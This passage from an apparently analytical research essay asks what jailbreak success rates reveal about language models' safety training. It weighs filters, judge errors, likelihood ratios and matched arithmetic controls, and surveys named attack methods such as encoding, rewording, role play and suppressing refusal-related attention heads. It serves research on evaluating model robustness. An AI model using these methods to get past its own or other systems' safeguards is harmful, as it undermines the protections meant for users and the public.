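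Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would take too many resources. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the two zeros in the table are weak evidence that these attacks would fail too.

### A low rate may belong to the product

Companies that offer a model through their own service can surround it with separate filters, which check the request, the answer or both. A user gets a harmful answer only if the model complies and the filters miss it:

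success rate = (chance that the model complies) × (chance that the filters miss it when the model complies)

Suppose one model complies with 60% of jailbroken requests, but its filters stop 95% of those cases. Another has no filters and complies with 3%. Attacks succeed 3% of the time against both products, although the first model is far worse at refusing them. This combined rate for model and filters may be all that matters to someone deciding which product to offer the public, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know what the model learned.

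Timm and colleagues tested all their models through the companies' services and point out that companies usually add defences of this kind. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. The zero attack success rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore evidence about safety training and filters together.

Results for particular subjects are equally ambiguous. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Either additional training on biology or a biology filter could explain this.

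The judge may also have contributed. In a check against human labels, FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of each jailbreak's biology successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. FAR.AI's count is therefore conservative, and a zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than a zero elsewhere.

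Ordinary refusals can also depend on the service. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* tested 19 leading models on identical prompts about biological research, and strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service, though with so few models the true ratio could plausibly lie between about 6 and 78. Safety policy was the reason code for 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals. The study attributes the difference to how users reach the model rather than to the model's weights.

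*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a safety index in December that treats refusals by a company's interface separately from refusals by the model. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This is a reasonable way to simulate what a determined attacker would face, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. But only the proprietary models' scores can include the effect of filters, so a gap between the two groups wouldn't show that the proprietary models had learned a better policy.

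The index also accounts for models that refuse too much, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to the refusals. A success rate can also be low because the attacker's search was weak, as in Carlini and colleagues' tests, or because the model couldn't understand the disguised request, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64. Testing harmless requests doesn't reveal either problem unless the tester disguises those requests in the same way.

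Researchers can measure an open model's own policy by running it without filters. With a closed model, they can do this only if the developer lets them switch the filters off, or if the service reports which component refused.

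## From a successful attack to a claim about the policy

Suppose an attack succeeds on an open model without filters, and the researchers used an accurate judge and counted the attempts fairly. Whether this supports the shortcut explanation depends on how likely the attack would have been to succeed if the model had learned the intended rule.

Call a policy shallow if it relies on surface cues, and sound if it applies the intended rule to ordinary requests, however users word them. (This is a different sense from the claim that safety training is shallow because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.) A sound policy may still be vulnerable to adversarial search. Bayes' rule then gives

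odds of a shallow policy after a success = odds before × [P(success if shallow) / P(success if sound but vulnerable)]

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the success is weak evidence either way. The figures in this table are invented, and the last column assumes the two kinds of policy were equally probable before the test.

| Attack | Success if shallow | Success if sound but vulnerable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shallow policy after a success |
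|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited search | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| One plain rewording | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |

The unlimited search succeeds against almost any model, so its success raises the probability that the policy is shallow by only one percentage point. The rewording succeeds less often, but its success is much stronger evidence of a shallow policy because it would rarely work against a sound one.

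When attacks fail, the unlimited search is more informative than the rewording. A failed search would lower the probability of a shallow policy from 50% to 17%, while a failed rewording would lower it only to 30%. But real searches have limits, and a weak one can fail against any policy, as the early text attacks on chat models did.

A successful attack is weaker evidence that a policy is shallow when the attacker has made more attempts. If each rewording independently has a 60% chance of succeeding against the shallow policy and a 5% chance against the sound one, a single attempt is 12 times as likely to succeed against the shallow policy. If the attacker tries ten rewordings, at least one will succeed almost always against the shallow policy and 40% of the time against the sound one, so the ratio falls to 2.5. With 50 rewordings, it falls to 1.08.

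Testing more requests would reliably separate the two policies only if their predicted failure rates were accurate. If the rates were exactly 99% for the shallow policy and 95% for the sound one, 990 successes in 1,000 independent attacks would favour the shallow policy by tens of billions to one. But nobody can predict a sound policy's failure rate under heavy search to within four points, and the judge's errors may be larger than that. The rewording test tolerates larger errors in the predicted rates, because the ratio would still be 6 if a sound policy failed it 10% of the time instead of 5%.

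A high ratio is evidence for the shallow policy only relative to the alternative in the denominator. Under mismatched generalization, a rewording might also succeed 60% of the time. If the three explanations were equally probable at the start, then after a success the shallow policy and mismatched generalization would each have a probability of 48%, and the sound policy would have a probability of 4%.

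### The argument that models never learned the rule

The February 2026 forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* draws a much stronger conclusion from jailbreaks. It argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will easily acquire human values because their training data is full of them. The author argues that if this view were true, the rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should be among the easiest to learn, because it is simple and common in the data, and AI companies have spent years reinforcing it.

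The author considers only clear cases, such as requests for a nerve agent recipe, to rule out other explanations. Models have learned from their training text that people would condemn an answer. No annotator marked such answers as good, so the training signal was correct. Companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks. Yet users find other techniques whenever companies block one, and jailbreak new models within days.

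The author concludes that the models learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which make them refuse familiar requests but fail on others. The author calls this inner misalignment, meaning that training rewarded the right behaviour but the models learned a different objective.

Much of this evidence is about as likely if the models are merely vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Image classifiers and KataGo went through the same cycle of repairs and new attacks. Zaremba and colleagues quote a 2024 talk in which Nicholas Carlini said of research on adversarial attacks that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". We should therefore expect years of failed repairs under either explanation. The speed with which people jailbreak new models is also weak evidence, because many start searching for attacks as soon as a model comes out.

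Some techniques on the post's list are better evidence that a policy relies on surface cues. Translating a request or putting it in the past tense takes no search, and a sound policy should usually refuse to give a nerve agent recipe in any language. Combining several techniques after a company has blocked each one is much closer to a search. The post calls them all "cheap tricks", but they should have very different likelihood ratios.

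In the comments, one reader cited a 2023 theorem by Wolf and colleagues. As *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it, if a model has any chance of a behaviour, then under some assumptions there is a long enough prompt that coerces the model into it. The reader first took this to mean that a prompt could make the behaviour almost certain, then reread the paper and withdrew the claim. The weaker reading still matters, because if every model with some chance of a harmful answer has a jailbreak, then the existence of one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't distinguish a shallow policy from a sound one.

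### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A footnote to the post rejects the vulnerability explanation because models seem to know the rule even while they break it. This is often true. For example, probes found strong signals of harm in requests that models went on to answer under prefill. But this rules out vulnerability only if an attack on a sound policy would also erase the model's knowledge of the rule.

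*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) provides a counterexample. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can exactly follow rules of the form "if P and Q, then R", up to a maximum input length. The network adds up the contributions of all the rules that apply and rounds the total for each conclusion to 0 or 1. The paper also proves that a suffix can cancel a rule by contributing a negative amount. If a rule adds 1 to "refuse" and the suffix adds −1, the total is 0 and the network doesn't refuse. The rule is still in the prompt, and the network processes it exactly as before.

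The suffix in this proof contains negative numbers, which never occur in the encoding of ordinary rules and facts. Xue and colleagues suggest that some real tokens might play the same role, but the proof doesn't establish this. They also trained small transformers on the task and searched for suffixes that would make them fail. The suffixes they found made the models forget a fact or ignore a rule at least 99% of the time, and forced an arbitrary set of conclusions 57% to 77% of the time. So a network can follow a rule accurately on normal inputs and still fail almost every time under attack.

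Research on chat models suggests something similar. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined two Llama chat models. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept 554 cases in which a model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and they measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction. Successful attacks suppressed certain heads in the early layers but left others in the middle layers strongly active.

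When the researchers suppressed eight of the early heads directly, with no attack in the prompt, the model's compliance with requests it normally refused rose from 0% to over 95%. They suggest that attacks may bypass safety training rather than break it, but note that some real attacks may work in other ways than through these heads. The surviving signal was a contribution to the refusal direction, so it might reflect alarming words rather than a judgement of harm.

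Even if the surviving signal accurately reflects harm, it is consistent with both explanations. Two models could detect harm equally well but fail for different reasons. Model A has learned to refuse only when it detects harm and the prompt looks like an ordinary chat message, because its safety data contained only such messages. Model B has learned to refuse whenever it detects harm, but an attacker can find text that stops detection from leading to refusal. Under attack, both models would detect the harm and answer anyway. Only model A would also answer harmful requests that happened to be in an unusual format, with no attacker involved.

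In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote the rules into the prompt, so the models had access to them. Almost all the models they tested still broke rules in straightforward cases, and simple search attacks made them fail significantly more often. A model can therefore break a rule stated in its prompt, with or without an attacker.

The footnote is a good objection to the narrower claim that jailbreaks work by hiding the harm from the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also counts against that claim, because the jailbreaks that most reduced models' perception of harm, distracting tasks and poems, did not have the highest success rates. But some attacks do hide the harm, so the footnote's premise doesn't hold for every jailbreak. In *HARC*, requests reworded by another model suppressed the harmfulness direction until the target model had begun to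 answer.

### Deception, personas and intent

Several commenters accepted that jailbreaks are a serious problem but denied that they show a lack of values. One compared a jailbroken model to the boy in the novel *Ender's Game* who destroys an alien planet because he believes the battle is a simulation. A deceived agent can do terrible harm and still accept the rule it breaks. Another commenter replied that jailbroken models, unlike the boy, are generally not mistaken about the facts.

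The disagreement was mainly about what most jailbreaks are like. A string of gibberish doesn't persuade the model of anything false, but many handwritten jailbreaks tell a story in which answering would be harmless or even kind. One commenter argued that such stories could work only if the model had absorbed some moral understanding, because a moral reason would have no effect on a model without any.

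This is a reasonable argument against the crudest shortcut, a list of forbidden words. But it needs a control that pairs the same request with a story of similar length that gives no moral reason to answer. If both stories worked equally well, the fictional setting would be a better explanation than deception. Deception is also a weak defence in the post's clear cases. A nerve agent recipe is dangerous whatever reason the user gives, so a sound policy would refuse even if the model believed the story.

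Another reply was that a language model can play many characters, and that values belong to a character rather than to the model. On this view, a jailbreak may replace the assistant with a character that never followed the rule, while the assistant's values remain intact. Andreoletti, defending the post in the comments, answered that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Alignment by default requires that developers can easily both train a well-behaved character and make it dominant. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence that making it dominant is not easy, but only weak evidence against the assistant's values. The commenter largely agreed about dominance.

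Andreoletti's answer seems right for a claim about the safety policy. The policy belongs to the whole model, so it can fail when the model's character changes. But a model that fails this way may not have relied on a surface cue to recognize harm, so the persona account still weakens the post's claim about narrow substitutes.

A real jailbreak can also be weak evidence about what a model is disposed to do. Suppose one of a million paraphrases of a harmless prompt leads to a harmful answer. A search could find that paraphrase, and the developer would have good reason to fix the problem. But it would be a mistake to infer that the model was trying to cause harm, since it behaved well on the other 999,999. Limiting the search to natural-sounding text would exclude gibberish, but the search could still find the one natural sentence that fails.

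### Attacks on cognition and attacks on generalization

In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Pfau proposes replacing the usual distinction between the two with one based on what the attack exploits. In this scheme, cognition attacks exploit the internal circuits of a particular model. These circuits are generally useful, but an unusual input can combine them in ways that produce absurd behaviour. Pfau's examples include optimized suffixes and requests in Base64.

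Generalization attacks exploit situations where a model's training data and learning method don't settle what it should do. In Pfau's example, a user asks how to build a bomb because someone has threatened to kill them otherwise. Training on ordinary questions usually doesn't determine the right response to this request.

Cognition attacks correspond closely to adversarial vulnerability. Generalization attacks cover more than shortcuts, because training can leave a case undecided without teaching the model a wrong cue. The attacker's level of access doesn't determine the type of attack, since someone who can read the weights might discover a gap in training, and someone who can only send prompts might discover a flaw in the circuits.

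Pfau expects progress on the two problems to differ as models become more capable. More ordinary training data and more exploration during training should steadily improve generalization, but their effect on cognition attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering the input should stop many cognition attacks, because they depend on unusual text, but it shouldn't help much against generalization attacks, which depend on the meaning of the request.

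These are predictions, and Pfau reports no experiments. The division can also be hard to apply. Pfau classes Base64 as an attack on cognition, while Wei and colleagues blamed a gap in safety training. Decoding the request before the model sees it would restore refusal under either explanation, so it wouldn't distinguish them. A better test would train the model to refuse encoded requests in a few formats, then try a format it understands but hasn't been trained to refuse. If the model still refused, the problem was probably missing training data.

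Some attacks probably belong in both groups. An optimized suffix may disturb the model's processing and also exploit its learned habit of giving helpful answers as lists.

### The same search against arithmetic

The likelihood ratio depends on how often a search succeeds against a model that has learned the rule. For refusal, nobody can be sure which models have learned it. Researchers could get around this by running the same search, with the same budget and on the same model, against an ability that generalizes well. Arithmetic is a good candidate because correct answers are unambiguous and anyone can write sums the model has never seen.

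Suppose an adversarial search breaks refusal on 95% of requests. If it also made the model fail 90% of the addition problems it normally gets right, the 95% would be weak evidence of a shallow policy, because the model can clearly add and yet would fail at it nearly as often. If it made the model fail only 10% of those problems, refusal would have some special weakness, although competing objectives might explain that weakness as well as a shortcut would.

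The two targets would need careful matching, because a model learned to answer requests before it learned to refuse some of them. A jailbreak therefore restores a familiar behaviour, whereas the model rarely gets a sum wrong. Researchers could match the targets by choosing a wrong answer that was about as improbable before the attack as the agreeable opening they use for harmful requests.

No published study seems to have made this comparison in full, but there is evidence that attacks can disrupt other abilities. Geiping and colleagues used the search method behind optimized suffixes to force a chat model to produce outputs unrelated to safety, such as a fixed sequence of numbers. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) found that adding irrelevant text to math problems could raise a reasoning model's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. *MSCR* (2025) reports that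 changing a single word in such problems significantly reduced the accuracy of nearly all the models tested.

Researchers have to check that the altered problem still has the same answer. When Rajeev and colleagues examined successful attacks by hand at an earlier stage of their work, only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning.

In *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) tried to make models fail at one-digit addition by giving them misleading arguments that another language model had written. They found arguments that made every model they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, give wrong answers. Steering a model to a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as causing any error. Training against the attacks helped a great deal but didn't make a model fully robust, and using 30,000 training examples instead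 of 500 made no appreciable difference on new attacks.

These models surely knew what two plus two is, so the result closely parallels a model that knows the rule and breaks it. The attacks may have worked through sycophancy, a tendency to repeat what a user confidently asserts, which Freeman and colleagues discuss as a related problem. One-digit addition is also a poor example of a general ability, because a model could memorize all the sums. Longer additions would make a better control.

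A search can also steer models that have had no safety training. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. For the 75 tokens that were already the most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. It even worked for some of the least likely tokens. The first few tokens of an answer often determine whether a chat model refuses, so it isn't surprising that a search can find a prompt that makes the model begin by agreeing. But a chat model's training may make an agreeable opening harder to reach than the tokens in this study were.

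Zaremba and colleagues came closest to running the missing control by using the same kinds of attack on arithmetic and on requests for help with misuse. One attacker was a language model that revised its prompt after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. Its success on arithmetic generally fell as OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, but on misuse requests it succeeded within a few attempts however long the models reasoned.

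Much of the apparent weakness of refusal compared with arithmetic may come from unclear rules and an overly strict judge. The attacker could rewrite misuse requests entirely, but on arithmetic it could write only in a passage that the models were told to ignore. Zaremba and colleagues found that rewriting often removed the harmful purpose and left a question that the safety policy might allow. When they gave the attacker the same freedom against a set of unambiguous safety rules, longer reasoning did help.

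Another of their attacks gives direct evidence that arithmetic can fail under search. They replaced some of the prompt's tokens with arbitrary vectors, which they adjusted using gradients. With enough of these vectors, the attack succeeded almost every time. An ordinary user can't enter such vectors, so the result shows what a very powerful search can do.

Angell and colleagues concluded from their transfer experiments that jailbreaks exploit a general flaw in how models represent text. If they are right, a matched search for adversarial inputs should cause errors in arithmetic as well as failures to refuse. If it caused only failures to refuse, the flaw would have to be more closely tied to safety training.

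### Tests that would distinguish the explanations

The table lists experiments whose results should differ between the two explanations. The middle column includes gaps in training coverage because several of these tests can't distinguish them from reliance on surface cues.

| Test | Result expected from surface cues or gaps in coverage | Result expected from a sound but vulnerable policy |
|---|---|---|
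| Reword harmful requests once, without feedback from the model | The model often complies | The model rarely complies, although a search still succeeds |
| Find likely cues in the safety data, then add them to harmless requests | The model refuses because of the cue | The model continues to answer |
| Paraphrase a successful jailbreak | It often still works | It usually stops working |
| Train on some failures, then write new examples of the same kind without a search | The new examples often succeed | The new examples fail, and only a new search succeeds |
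| Run a matched search against refusal and arithmetic | Refusal is much easier to break | Both are about equally easy to break |

Researchers running the rewording test should choose the wordings in advance. They should also include harmless requests in the same style, to detect a model that refuses too much.

Adding cues to harmless requests is the best test for a shortcut in particular, because a gap in coverage alone would not explain why the model refuses them. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model might use a combination of words, or a cue that makes it comply rather than refuse.

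Paraphrasing gives the least decisive result, because it could weaken a handwritten jailbreak without stopping it. It might also remove the surface cue that made the jailbreak work.

The attempts to repair KataGo showed that a repair has to be tested with both new examples and a new search for attacks. If the repaired model handled new examples and lost only to attacks found by a long search, that would favour adversarial vulnerability as the explanation. If simple variations of the original attack still defeated it, as new kinds of ring defeated KataGo, it probably hadn't learned the general rule.

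Comparing matched requests can show whether a jailbreak affects a model's judgement of harm or only its response to the prompt's format. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammar and output format, and places both inside the same role-play prompt. If a model refuses both, it is probably reacting to the format, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done. If it refuses only the harmful one, it still distinguishes between them. If it answers both, the role play has stopped it from refusing, but this alone doesn't show whether the cause was a shortcut, a vulnerability or competing objectives.

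Researchers can test for competing objectives by removing the instruction that conflicts with refusing and leaving the harmful request unchanged. When Wei and colleagues did this with their attack that tells the model to begin its reply agreeably, GPT-4 complied much less often. A surface cue in the request would not explain that drop, because the request had not changed.
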